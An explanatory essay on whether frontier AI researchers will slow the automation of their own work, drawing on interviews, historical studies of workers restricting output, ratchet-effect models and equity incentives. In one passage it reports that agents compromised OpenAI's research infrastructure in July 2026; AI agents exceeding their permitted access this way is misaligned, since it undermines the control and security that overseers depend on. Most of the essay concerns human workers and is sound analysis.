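# Will AI researchers slow the automation of their own research work?

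## What is being automated, and what slowing it would mean

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the engineering and scientific work that improves AI systems. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, are openly working towards it. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their researchers and engineers build AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little help, such as writing code or running an experiment, and are among the first to use them. These agents might take over their work. But the researchers and engineers also improve the agents and decide each day how much work to give them, so they could delay, steer or speed up the change.

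Their choice matters because automation could accelerate AI progress. Better AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, and so on, without more chips. This is the software feedback loop. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an expert workshop report, describes the risk that people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to respond to each new capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that acceleration would also bring the benefits of AI forward and could speed up safety work. A delay would therefore give companies and governments more time to prepare, but people would wait longer for the benefits.

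### What AI researchers do all day

Much of an AI researcher's job is engineering. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers to describe their work. They described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, and said coding and debugging took far longer, even for senior people. One had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, a way for a language model to relate the words of a text to one another with less computation.

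The most detailed public list of the tasks is Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, borrowed the idea from O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its own list has more than sixty tasks in six phases. The examples here draw on the descriptions by Epoch AI and Owen:

1. Decide what to work on and where to put resources. A lead researcher judges whether a new training recipe deserves a much larger trial.
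2. Design ideas and engineering plans. A researcher works out an experiment to test whether sparse attention makes a model less accurate.
3. Build code and datasets. An engineer rewrites the model's code to use sparse attention.
4. Run training, tests and hardware. Someone watches a training run, catches a fault as it develops and gets the run going again.
5. Analyse the results. A researcher tries to find out why the numbers are wrong although the code raised no error.
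6. Communicate findings and decisions. A team member writes a memo on the main lessons.

Automation will probably not reach all six phases at once. Owen's interviewees disagreed widely about pace, but all eight expected engineering to be automated first. A year later, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen of them distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI system can easily produce any number of ideas.

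### From help to full automation

AI research can be automated to different degrees. In the mildest form, AI helps a researcher, for example by suggesting a fix for a bug, while the researcher stays in charge and reviews everything. At the next stage, AI does whole tasks under direction. The researcher asks for a test of sparse attention, and the agent writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. Under full automation, AI systems run the entire process, including choosing what to study next. Field and colleagues' interviewees described much the same progression. One, a professor, expected humans to become the bottleneck (the slowest necessary step) in the last stage, and said "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

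A company can be at several of these stages at once because each task is automated at its own pace. Epoch AI rates every task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI assists, and at 4, it leads while a person supervises and approves. Planning tends to lag behind execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it.

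This unevenness affects how much power staff have over the pace. Speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts come to take up most of the time, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight of them coding. If agents cut the coding time to almost nothing, two weeks of human work remain. A one-week delay by a person would then lengthen the project by half, rather than by a tenth. So staff may gain influence over the pace as automation advances, at least until agents take over the remaining tasks too. Toner and colleagues found that experts disagree on whether that will happen quickly, slowly or never.

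In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In his post, reproduced in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he conceded, "We may totally fail at this goal." He set the 2028 goal partly to avoid arguing over the meaning of artificial general intelligence, a term he called "hugely overloaded" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*).

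OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, based on its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. This is automation of whole tasks under direction, and the definition allows substantial human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

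The automated AI researcher, still targeted for March 2028, is a vaguer goal. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance both AI capabilities and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the same goal as an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. The two descriptions are consistent only if supervision means setting goals and checking results without directing each step. Even then, people would keep some control, so the goal falls short of full automation. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself.

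### How an employee can slow or steer the change

An employee who wants less automation, or a different kind, has many options short of walking out. The hardest to detect is output restriction, which means deliberately producing less than one could while appearing to work normally. For example, a researcher might keep four agents busy and let the manager believe that four is the limit. Another option is adoption resistance, which means declining, delaying or undermining the use of a new tool or method. A researcher might, for instance, use the tool only for trivial jobs.

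Withholding know-how might do more damage than either. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its AI model Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. One engineer said the biggest obstacle was probably the "cold start problem", meaning that Claude started each task without the engineer's extensive knowledge of how the team's code worked. An employee who never writes that knowledge down limits what the agent can do and remains hard to replace.

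Other ways of slowing automation look like ordinary good practice, and often are. Staff can insist on human review. Chan and colleagues note that automated researchers could produce far more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people do. If a person must approve each result, that person's reading speed limits the whole process. Staff can also shape automation, which means influencing which tasks are automated, in what order and under whose control, without stopping it. In 2025, Anthropic's employees were already doing a version of this by handing over work that was dull or easy to check and keeping high-level design for themselves, though many called the boundary a "moving target". Shaping of this kind may not slow automation, and may even speed it up if people give agents the jobs that agents do best.

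Employees can also resist openly, by speaking out, striking or resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In a research strike, staff stay in their jobs but withhold work that would significantly improve a core product. Google DeepMind employees in London have considered one in a dispute over military uses of AI, according to AutoKaam's *DeepMind London Unionizes, Cracks Google's Pentagon Pitch*. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left OpenAI over its shift of resources from experimental work to ChatGPT (The Irish Times, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*). His dispute was about research priorities, not automation, but researchers could resign over automation in the same way. Frequent departures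 can interrupt projects that rest on knowledge built up inside a team (Axios, 2026, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*), but someone who resigns gives up any further say in what the company does.

One person can do most of these things alone, but probably to little effect, because a manager can give the task to a colleague or an agent, and competitors carry on regardless. Employees have more leverage when they act together, because the employer has fewer substitutes for them. But each person has to trust the others to hold firm, and nobody wants to be the only one who stopped. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a forum post, proposes starting with a survey that asks staff whether they would sign a conditional pledge, one that takes effect only if, for example, enough colleagues sign too. Between acting alone and acting together, many people may each hold back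 a little for the same reason without any agreement to do so, and the total effect could be large.

### Why they might want to

The most obvious motive for slowing automation is to protect one's job and standing. An Anthropic employee described the feeling of "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". A second motive is pride in the craft. Another employee, a programmer for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era for me" and said that feeling competent at programming was a core part of their professional satisfaction. The third is fear of the consequences for everyone else. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

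The third motive is by far the most common in what researchers say. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that the job researchers at top AI companies worry most about automating is "their own". In the interviews behind this claim, researchers raised other risks more often than unemployment. Of the 25 interviewed, 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and 18 worried that it would amplify other risks. Only six raised the loss of jobs or human relevance. These figures need some caution because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample was not random, and the questions were about risk. People may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that they are worried about the world than about their own salary.

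One person can have several of these motives. One Anthropic employee worried about losing coding skills mainly because supervising AI safely requires them, which is a concern about both craft and safety. Still, the motives should lead to different behaviour. Someone protecting their job has reason to hide that they are slowing automation, and might stop if the company guaranteed the job. Someone who takes pride in the craft would keep the interesting tasks and give the dull ones to AI. Someone afraid of the consequences gains little by slowing a single team while competitors speed up, so they have reason to act openly and seek limits that bind every company.

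### When slowness is not reluctance

Slowing automation means making it arrive later than the available tools, computing power and budgets would allow. Progress may also be slow because one of these is lacking, so slow progress alone does not show that anyone is holding back.

Researchers may decline to use AI for some tasks because the tools do them poorly. In an August 2025 survey, some of Anthropic's staff reported spending more time on tasks when Claude helped, because they had to clean up its code. The tasks that staff kept from Claude also closely resembled those on which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found AI to be less useful than developers expected, so declining to use Claude for them looks like good judgement. But models have improved so much since the survey that poor performance is now a weaker reason to decline.

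Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. A company can also slow its own research for reasons other than reluctant staff. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the computing power going into one major type of training fell sharply. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Astra's use of chips fell by a further 59.2 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of what it lost, so Astra's figures alone would have overstated the slowdown in research.

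Good evidence of reluctance would be people choosing not to use a tool that works, even though they had the computing power and budget to use it. One Anthropic engineer reported doing nearly this, but only "every once in a while". To stay sharp, the engineer would not ask Claude for help even when sure it could solve the problem.

People hold three main views of what researchers will do. The first is that, to protect their jobs, researchers will hold back on automating their work, and employers will struggle to notice because the researchers know best what the agents could do. The second is that they will automate their own work willingly because they gain from it, enjoy it or expect a competitor to do it anyway. The third is that they will slow automation for the sake of safety, openly and if possible together, because so many of them think full automation is dangerous.

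## The case that researchers will hold back to protect their jobs

The evidence for this view comes from other kinds of worker. For more than a century, engineers, sociologists and economists have described factory workers who could produce more but chose not to because they expected to suffer for it later. Applying these studies to AI researchers is an inference, but the two situations are alike in one important way. An AI researcher often knows better than any manager how much of the job an agent could do, and may lose out if the manager learns it.

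### Slow work in factories

*The Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911) gave the best-known early account of deliberate slow working, or "soldiering". Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who reorganised factories to raise their output, thought soldiering was almost universal in them. He called ordinary laziness natural soldiering. He worried more about systematic soldiering, in which workers thought carefully about their own interests and slowed down to keep "their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done".

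Taylor explained that employers have a figure in mind for what each class of worker should earn in a day. If they get proof that a job can go faster, they will sooner or later demand the faster pace for little or no extra pay. So every worker benefits if nobody supplies that proof. Older men taught this to younger ones and pressured anyone who wanted to set a record not to, because he would earn more only for a while, and everyone who came after would have to work harder for the old wage.

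Taylor timed one energetic labourer who walked to and from work at three to four miles an hour but slowed to about one when he arrived. The man pushed a full wheelbarrow quickly to get rid of the load sooner, then walked back slowly with it empty. Taylor also wrote that men would hold down the output of machines they were running, even when a large increase would have meant no extra work for them. This is the closest of his examples to the case of AI agents, because the agent does the work and laziness is therefore a poor explanation for a researcher leaving it idle.

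His figures deserve less trust, because they are round estimates and he was promoting his own system. He wrote that many men did only a third to a half of a proper day's work. He also said that companies using his system, which employed at least 50,000 people, had on average doubled their output per worker and per machine.

Taylor thought unions encouraged slow working. Stanley Mathewson, who ran the Chamber of Commerce in Springfield, Ohio, studied workers who had no union. He took eleven jobs in two industrial centres, including labourer, machine operator and skilled mechanic, and lived with working people in their homes. Six other workers sent him reports from elsewhere. His book, *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers*, also drew on interviews with about 350 workers and 65 executives, and recorded 223 instances of restriction at 105 establishments (summarised in US Bureau of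 Labor Statistics, 1931). He counted only cases where workers clearly intended to restrict output, and left out laziness and neglect.

Many of the cases involved piece rates, a fixed sum for each item finished. In one department of a large tyre plant, workers pushed their earnings up to $12 a day and the company immediately cut the rate. After that they believed $7 was the most it would pay, and took care not to earn more. In another department the rate was 10 cents a piece and the accepted limit was $9 a day, so the men built 90 pieces and stopped. Some workers found better ways of doing a job and hid them from managers. They used these to finish sooner or more easily, then covered the difference with needless delays. Others finished more than they reported and saved the surplus for a bad day. One gang got its figures wrong and turned in about 5 percent more than it meant to, and the company's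 time-study man cut its rates.

AI researchers earn salaries, not piece rates, but Mathewson found that workers on hourly pay also restricted their output. A man who inspected roller bearings said that whenever he met a new demand, the managers asked for more. If he slowed down, they asked him to keep up his best pace all the time. Some longtime workers got away with doing less because they had never done more.

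Workers also feared losing their jobs once they finished the work. This fear was strongest in construction, where people knew they would be out of work when the building was done, so they stretched out the last weeks. Foremen shared the worry because they wanted to keep their groups together and prevent lay-offs. In some of Mathewson's cases, the boss hinted that workers should restrict their output or ordered them to.

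The executives noticed much less restriction. About 20 percent thought it was a minor problem or none at all, and another 65 percent or so said they had reduced it to a minimum or ended it, usually with a new bonus plan. Yet much of Mathewson's material came from the plants of executives who used such plans, so a manager's confidence that nobody is holding back is weak evidence. Mathewson's evidence is also limited, because he looked for restriction and did not try to measure how common it was. He acknowledged that many employees worked unpaid overtime or drove themselves too hard.

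### Quotas and how workers enforced them

A secret limit on output is hard to maintain if any worker can earn a bonus by breaking it. In November 1931, researchers began observing how fourteen men protected such a limit in the bank wiring room at Hawthorne, a Western Electric factory near Chicago. The men assembled switching equipment for telephone exchanges, and part of their pay depended on what the whole group produced, so in principle each man gained from higher output. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson reported in *Management and the Worker* (1939) that the men had settled on two finished units as a proper day's work. They mocked anyone who went much faster as a "rate-buster" and anyone who did too little as a "chiseler", and sometimes punched an offender on the upper arm. They also smoothed the figures they reported, so that one day looked much like the next. Managers had the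 authority to give the men orders, but nothing forced the men to report accurately.

Roethlisberger and Dickson thought the quota mainly protected the group's way of life from outside interference. Later critics thought they had dismissed money too quickly. The observations took place during the Depression, when the factory was laying people off, so the men had an obvious reason not to finish the work early.

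Other parts of the Hawthorne research have come under heavier criticism. Its best-known lesson, that output rises when managers take a friendly interest in their workers, came largely from an earlier experiment with women who assembled relays. A later statistical analysis of nearly five years of data from that experiment explained about 90 percent of the variation in output, mostly by managerial discipline, economic adversity and the quality of the raw materials. The reanalysis does not cast doubt on the quota in the bank wiring room, but it is a reason to try economic explanations first. At an AI company, a job guarantee might end restriction of output if the cause is fear of losing the job, but it might change little if the cause is loyalty to colleagues.

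In the mid-1940s, the sociologist Donald Roy ran a drill in a machine shop on piece rates and restricted his own output. He drew on his production records for *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), which described several kinds of restriction where others had seen one. On easy jobs, operators earned up to an accepted limit and then stopped, for fear of a rate cut. On hard jobs, they had little hope of beating the guaranteed hourly wage, so they took the guarantee and slowed down. Roy's output tended to fall near the limit or well below it. It would have been hard to tell the two kinds of slowness apart from the shop's totals alone. It would be hard to identify reluctance from an AI company's usage figures for the same reason, since people also leave agents idle on tasks the agents do badly.

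Thirty years later, Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator and discovered that his employer was the successor to Roy's. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he asked why workers worked as hard as they did, while most earlier writers had asked why they didn't work harder. The operators still would not turn in more than about 140 percent of the standard rate, because they expected a cut if they did. Below that limit, they often strained to produce. They treated beating the standard as a game, which made the shift pass faster and won respect for those who played it well.

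Burawoy's operators worked hard and restricted output in the same week, and AI researchers might do the same. Someone who enjoys the work could work hard to get agents to run more and more of an experiment, then conceal only that the agents can now run all of it without a researcher.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call the pattern in these cases the ratchet effect. Employers respond to high output by demanding more for the same pay, so workers have reason to hide how much they can do. Martin Weitzman modelled it in 1980 for planned economies, where a factory that beat one year's target could expect a higher one the next. Robert Gibbons applied similar reasoning to piece rates in 1987.

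A very simple version captures the choice. Suppose that showing high output earns a worker a one-off gain, *g*, such as a bonus. In every later period it costs the worker *c*, because the employer now expects more. People usually give future costs less weight than present ones, so the model multiplies each cost by a discount factor, *d*, once for every period of delay. A *d* close to 1 describes someone who cares about the future almost as much as the present. The cost in the next period then counts as *dc* today, the one after that as *d*²*c*, and so on for ever:

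*dc* + *d*²*c* + *d*³*c* + … = *dc*/(1 − *d*)

The worker holds back when *g* is less than *dc*/(1 − *d*).

Suppose showing the output earns a worker a one-time bonus of 10 but costs 3 in each later period. If the worker's *d* is 0.9, the later costs add up to 0.9 × 3 / 0.1, or 27, which exceeds the bonus, so the worker hides the output. With a *d* of 0.5, they add up to only 3, so the worker shows it and takes the bonus. Hiding becomes the better choice once *d* rises above about 0.77.

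An employer could try to solve the problem by promising never to raise its demands, but workers have good reason to doubt this. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) notes that a company can get around such a promise by moving the worker to a new job on different terms, redefining the old job, or giving the old job to someone new at a lower rate.

Competition between employers offers better protection, at least in some cases. In *The Ratchet Effect And The Market For Second-Hand Workers*, Macleod and Kenemoto showed that competition for experienced workers can remove the reason to hide ability, because an employer that punishes talent with heavier demands risks losing the worker to a competitor. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so a brilliant researcher has little to fear from showing their ability. But competition protects researchers only when they reveal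 what they can do themselves. If they prove that an agent can do the job, every rival with a similar agent also has less reason to hire them. Macleod and Kenemoto also pointed to Gibbons's result that piece rates always lead to inefficiency when the firm cannot see how difficult the job is, and research managers often cannot see this.

AI agents are more like new techniques than like individual talent. Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, noted that firms seem to cut piece rates whenever workers earn too much, so workers restrict output and keep good ideas to themselves, even though people paid by the piece should welcome a technique that raises output. In their model this is inevitable in a competitive environment, but firms in less competitive situations can sometimes use piece rates to win cooperation. Carmichael and Macleod thought this fitted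 the history of nineteenth-century English cotton spinning and of Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer.

Competition helps in one model and does harm in the other, plausibly because workers can take their ability to the next employer, but a firm keeps a technique, such as a method for getting agents to run experiments unaided, once it has seen it. Frontier AI companies' promises to staff might be more believable because the companies are few and well funded, but racing one another might make those promises harder to keep.

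### Experiments on the ratchet effect

It is hard to prove that workers are holding back, because observers rarely know how much they can do. Cardella and Depew addressed this problem with a simple task. They asked people, mostly students, at Texas Tech University to stuff and seal fundraising letters in two ten-minute periods. One set of participants earned 20 cents a letter throughout, so they had no reason to hold back, and their output showed how much such people could do. The others also started at 20 cents but knew the rate could fall to 10 cents in the second period. For some, it fell if they personally finished more than 29 letters in the first period. For others, it fell for all seven people in the session if at least four of them did. Some of these groups could talk in private for three minutes before they started.

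| Condition | People | Average letters in first period | Share who made 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of a pay cut | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| Cut depends on own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Cut depends on the group, no talking | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Cut depends on the group, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

People who faced a personal threat made about 15 percent fewer letters. More than a third of them stopped at 28 or 29, compared with 2 percent of those who faced no threat. This bunching just under a limit is strong evidence that they held back on purpose, because tiredness or lack of skill would not produce it.

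The group results matter more for AI companies, since a company is likely to judge from many people's work whether agents can replace them. When participants could not talk, restriction almost disappeared. Each person could work at full speed and hope that the others would hold back, and enough people did so that the group's restraint failed. Three minutes of conversation brought much of the restriction back, even though participants worked behind screens and could not check on one another afterwards. The effect of talking is a little less certain than the effect of a personal threat. Talking clearly increased the share of people who stayed under the limit, but its effect on average output was only marginally significant.

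Cardella and Depew also found that people who restricted their output were less productive later, probably because they had practised less. The simple model leaves out this effect. People who faced no threat improved with practice, from 34.6 letters in the first period to 44.7 in the second. A researcher who leaves agents idle may likewise fall behind colleagues in knowing how to use them.

Participants in the experiment knew the exact limit and the exact penalty, which made their choice unusually clear. In a real workplace, the effect can almost vanish. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports a test in a large warehouse where workers earned a bonus for their speed compared with a target. The company randomly divided 1,294 new hires into two groups. For one group only, it used workers' current speed to set their future targets,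 so working fast now would make the bonus harder to earn later. Under the paper's model, fully rational workers in that group should have slowed down by at least 5.5 percent. They slowed down by 0.1 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. A second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, found a slowdown of 1 percent.

These workers did care about money, since their effort had risen by 12.5 percent when the company first added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly wages. Most of them seem not to have noticed the catch. In an online follow-up, Abeler and colleagues gave workers from the same warehouse either the complicated scheme or a simpler one with the same kind of catch. When asked how best to respond, 19 percent of those with the complicated scheme mentioned the effect on later pay, compared with 44 percent of those with the simpler one. Workers who did better on a short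 test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were also more likely to notice the catch and to slow down.

AI researchers would probably notice the threat to their jobs, since they solve harder puzzles for a living and the threat isn't hidden in a bonus formula. The Anthropic employee who spoke of coming to work "to put myself out of a job" had clearly noticed it. But researchers would have to estimate how much a good demonstration today changes their chance of losing their jobs in two years, which is harder than what the warehouse workers had to estimate. People may not act on a risk that vague, even if they know it exists.

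Workers outside the laboratory have restricted their output when the reward for working slowly was easy to see. Cardella and Depew describe an experiment at a tree-planting firm, where planters worked more slowly in a trial period if low output could get them a higher piece rate.

### How this could happen in an AI company

A researcher's team might allow a week to test whether sparse attention makes a model less accurate, and an agent might finish the whole test overnight. If the researcher reports this, the next plan may contain five such tests a week, each of which someone has to check. Mathewson's inspector of roller bearings would have recognised this ratchet, in which faster work leads to higher targets. The researcher can avoid it by waiting a few days to report the result.

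The researcher has more to lose if the agent could also have decided that the test was worth doing, because proving this may lead to the loss of the researcher's job. In the model, *c* is then the difference between this job and the next best one in every later period, which could be very large for people with the pay and shares that frontier AI companies offer. The gain, *g*, is also large, since automating a piece of research is the sort of achievement that earns promotion. The argument for holding back requires the lasting loss to be larger than this gain.

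Research is also harder to observe than factory work. Managers at the tyre plant could count tyres, but a research manager who sees an experiment fail cannot easily tell whether the idea was bad, the test was careless or the researcher stopped trying. Taylor noticed that employers who suspected a job could be done faster rarely forced the pace without a record to prove it. Such records are scarce in research because people seldom do exactly the same experiment twice.

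Researchers also keep in their heads much of what an agent would need to know. Taylor wrote that the "traditional knowledge" of a trade belonged mostly to its workers, and that managers should gather it and reduce it to rules. AI companies try something similar when they ask staff to write down how a system works for an agent, or to correct the agent until it gets a task right. Sparse notes would slow this down, and they would probably not look suspicious because most engineers dislike writing documentation.

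The people best placed to notice researchers holding back may not want to. A team leader whose standing depends on the team's size has the same reason as Mathewson's foremen to keep the group together. Such a leader might accept an estimate of one week without asking many questions and pass it up to an executive who knows even less about the work.

But an AI company has advantages that a factory in the 1920s did not. Agents can leave a record of every command they run. A suspicious manager can try an agent on the same task, which is much easier than learning to build tyres. Outside testers also publish what the agents can do, so an employee cannot hide that agents write good code in general. An employee could still hide something narrower, such as that an agent can now cope with one team's peculiar software, or that a certain way of dividing up a task makes the agent far more reliable.

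Few of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed raised the loss of jobs, so the interviews give this view little direct support. People who were hiding output might well keep quiet about it, but their silence isn't evidence that they are hiding any, so the view needs other support. If many teams' reported output stopped just short of the level at which managers raised targets, as the letters did at 28 and 29, hidden capacity would be the most likely explanation. The view would also gain support if a team's agents achieved much more soon after the company guaranteed the team members' jobs.

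### When holding back does not pay

Even a selfish researcher may have no reason to hold back if the job is unlikely to last anyway. So far *d* has measured patience, but it also has to include the chance that the job still exists in the next period. Suppose a researcher is perfectly patient but sees a 50 percent chance each quarter that the job will disappear whatever they do. Then *d* is 0.5, the later losses from showing high output come to only 3, and the researcher should take the gain of 10.

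A fixed end date has a similar effect. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. In December 2026, someone who expected their job to end then had about five quarters left. With a *d* of 0.9 per quarter, five quarters of losses add up to about 11, which makes holding back just worthwhile. Four quarters add up to about 9.3, which is no longer enough. These numbers are only illustrative, and OpenAI's goal still leaves people supervising, but belief in rapid automation could weaken the motive to resist it. On this reasoning, the researchers most likely to hold back are those who think their jobs could last for many years.

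Mathewson's construction workers seem to contradict this, because they slowed down most when the building was nearly finished. But they controlled when it was finished, and each day they delayed earned them another day's pay. AI researchers rarely have that control, since colleagues and competitors are working on the same problem and can solve it without them.

The biggest difficulty is that one researcher's restraint saves no job if colleagues carry on. To include this in the model, let *p* be the chance that a researcher's silence is what keeps the company from finding out. Holding back is then worthwhile only if *g* is less than *p* times *dc*/(1 − *d*). With a gain of 10 and later costs of 27, *p* has to be above 37 percent.

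In a team of eight where a single demonstration would convince the manager, one member's silence matters only if the other seven also stay silent. If each of them independently has a 90 percent chance of staying silent, the chance that all seven do is 48 percent, and holding back is still worthwhile. If each has an 80 percent chance, the combined chance falls to 21 percent, and it makes more sense to give the demonstration and get the credit. In a group of a hundred, even a 99 percent chance of silence from each member is very slightly too low to make holding back worthwhile. The relevant group is also larger than one company, because a method discovered at Google DeepMind can make a job at Anthropic unnecessary.

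Talking helped the letter-stuffers, and AI researchers can talk all day. But the experimental groups had seven members and needed only four to stay under the limit. The bank wiring men also worked side by side at similar tasks, so they could see who was going too fast, and they had ways to punish him, starting with ridicule. A researcher who asks colleagues to conceal what an agent can do is asking them to deceive their employer, quite possibly in a company chat channel, and only one of them would have to report it for the employer to find out. Whether staff could hold together openly, for example in a research strike, is a separate question, because open action doesn't require secrecy.

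Researchers might also decide that automation doesn't threaten their jobs. Taylor thought it a fallacy that higher output destroys jobs. He gave the example of shoes. Machines had made them so cheap that people who once bought a pair every five years now bought one or two pairs a year, and the industry employed more workers than before. Cheaper experiments could likewise lead companies to run many more of them and to want more people to direct them. Researchers who expect this have a small *c*, or none, and should automate as much as possible. The comparison fails if agents also learn to direct the experiments, because shoe machines never replaced the people who ran the factory.

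These objections are weakest for specialists. Suppose one engineer knows how to rescue a certain kind of failing training run, has never fully explained it to anyone, and expects the work to last for years. No colleague can give the demonstration instead, so *p* is close to 1, and *d* is high. If agents have already taken over most of the coding around that engineer, a delay in the remaining human work also slows the project most. Several such people could slow the same project by each withholding a different piece of knowledge, without agreeing to do so or knowing that the others were doing it.

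## The case that researchers will automate their own work willingly

On this view, managers would hardly need to push AI researchers to automate their own work, because many took the job to build systems that could do it and would also profit from the result. Frontier AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, which makes them owners. In Roy's shop, a machinist who found a faster way to do a job could expect a lower rate for it, while the owners kept the gain.

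### A share of the gain

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, estimated that its 5,300 employees then held about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. At least 400 early hires stood to have $100 million or more. The average is a poor guide to what any one employee held, because the company's prospectus gives only totals, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). But the gains seem to have been widespread. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) puts the number of new millionaires, on paper, at 5,100.

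OpenAI also pays its employees generously. Its stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. In August 2025 it also gave research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, some worth several million dollars, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Calcalist.

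Shares change the sums in the ratchet model. There, a researcher holds back if the one-off gain from showing what an agent can do is smaller than the later losses, *L*, multiplied by *p*, the chance that silence keeps the company from finding out. It now helps to split the gain in two. Let *b* be the personal reward, such as a bonus, and *s* the rise in the value of the researcher's shares. Only the person who gives the demonstration gets *b*, but every shareholder gets *s*, whoever gives it. Holding back is then worthwhile only if

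*b* < *p*(*L* − *s*)

If *s* is larger than *L*, the right-hand side is negative and holding back never pays, however well colleagues keep the secret.

Rough figures show how the answer can change. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month. Suppose a researcher's next best job would be worth $150,000 less each quarter. With a *d* of 0.9, the later losses come to $1.35 million. A specialist whom no colleague could replace, so that *p* is 1, would turn down a $500,000 bonus and keep quiet. But suppose the specialist also holds $44 million in shares, and the demonstration raises the company's value by 2 percent. The shares gain $880,000, which brings the total gain with the bonus to $1.38 million. This exceeds the losses, so the specialist should give the demonstration.

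However, 2 percent of Anthropic's value at listing was $30 billion, and hardly any single demonstration would be worth that much. Automating most of AI research might be, but one researcher contributes only a small part of that work. So shares give staff a reason to want automation to succeed, though they give each person little reason to provide a demonstration. A large personal reward works better. A $2 million bonus would be enough to persuade the specialist, even without shares.

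Shares may matter more after a researcher loses the job. A machinist who lost his job had no further claim on what the faster machine earned, whereas a researcher keeps any shares they own outright. Someone with tens of millions of dollars may also not care much about losing $150,000 a quarter, so losing the job could matter far less to them than you would expect from the figures.

Peer pressure might also push researchers to automate rather than hold back. In a company where employees own shares, a person who hides what an agent can do costs colleagues money. The men in the bank wiring room shared in their group's pay and still enforced a quota, so shared pay is not enough by itself. But they worked under the threat of lay-offs, and unlike a shareholder, a man who was laid off kept no stake in the company.

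Unvested stock gives researchers a reason to be cautious about automating their own work. In November 2026, about 1.03 billion of the shares in Anthropic's employee pool were restricted stock units that had not yet vested, meaning staff would receive them only if they stayed for a set time. At $83 a share, they were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. People who automated themselves out of a job before their shares vested could lose far more than the $1.35 million in the example. The company could remove this reason for caution by promising that anyone whose job is automated keeps the shares.

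### Who joins, and what earns respect

Frontier AI companies have been open about what they want to build. Altman announced OpenAI's goals for automating AI research in October 2025, so since at least then, anyone who hated the idea has had good reason to work elsewhere. The people who stayed or joined are presumably more comfortable with it than researchers in general, although some may have joined to influence the work from inside.

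Anthropic also tries to select people by motive. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. One candidate remembered being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another person, writing on the anonymous workplace site Blind, said they had told the interviewer they would not be happy. They thought the answer was received badly.

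If the question works, it keeps out some of the people most likely to hold back for selfish reasons. But it favours people who would accept a halt for safety, which is different from being keen to automate. It is also easy to prepare for, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source Mills cites. He has since asked new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*).

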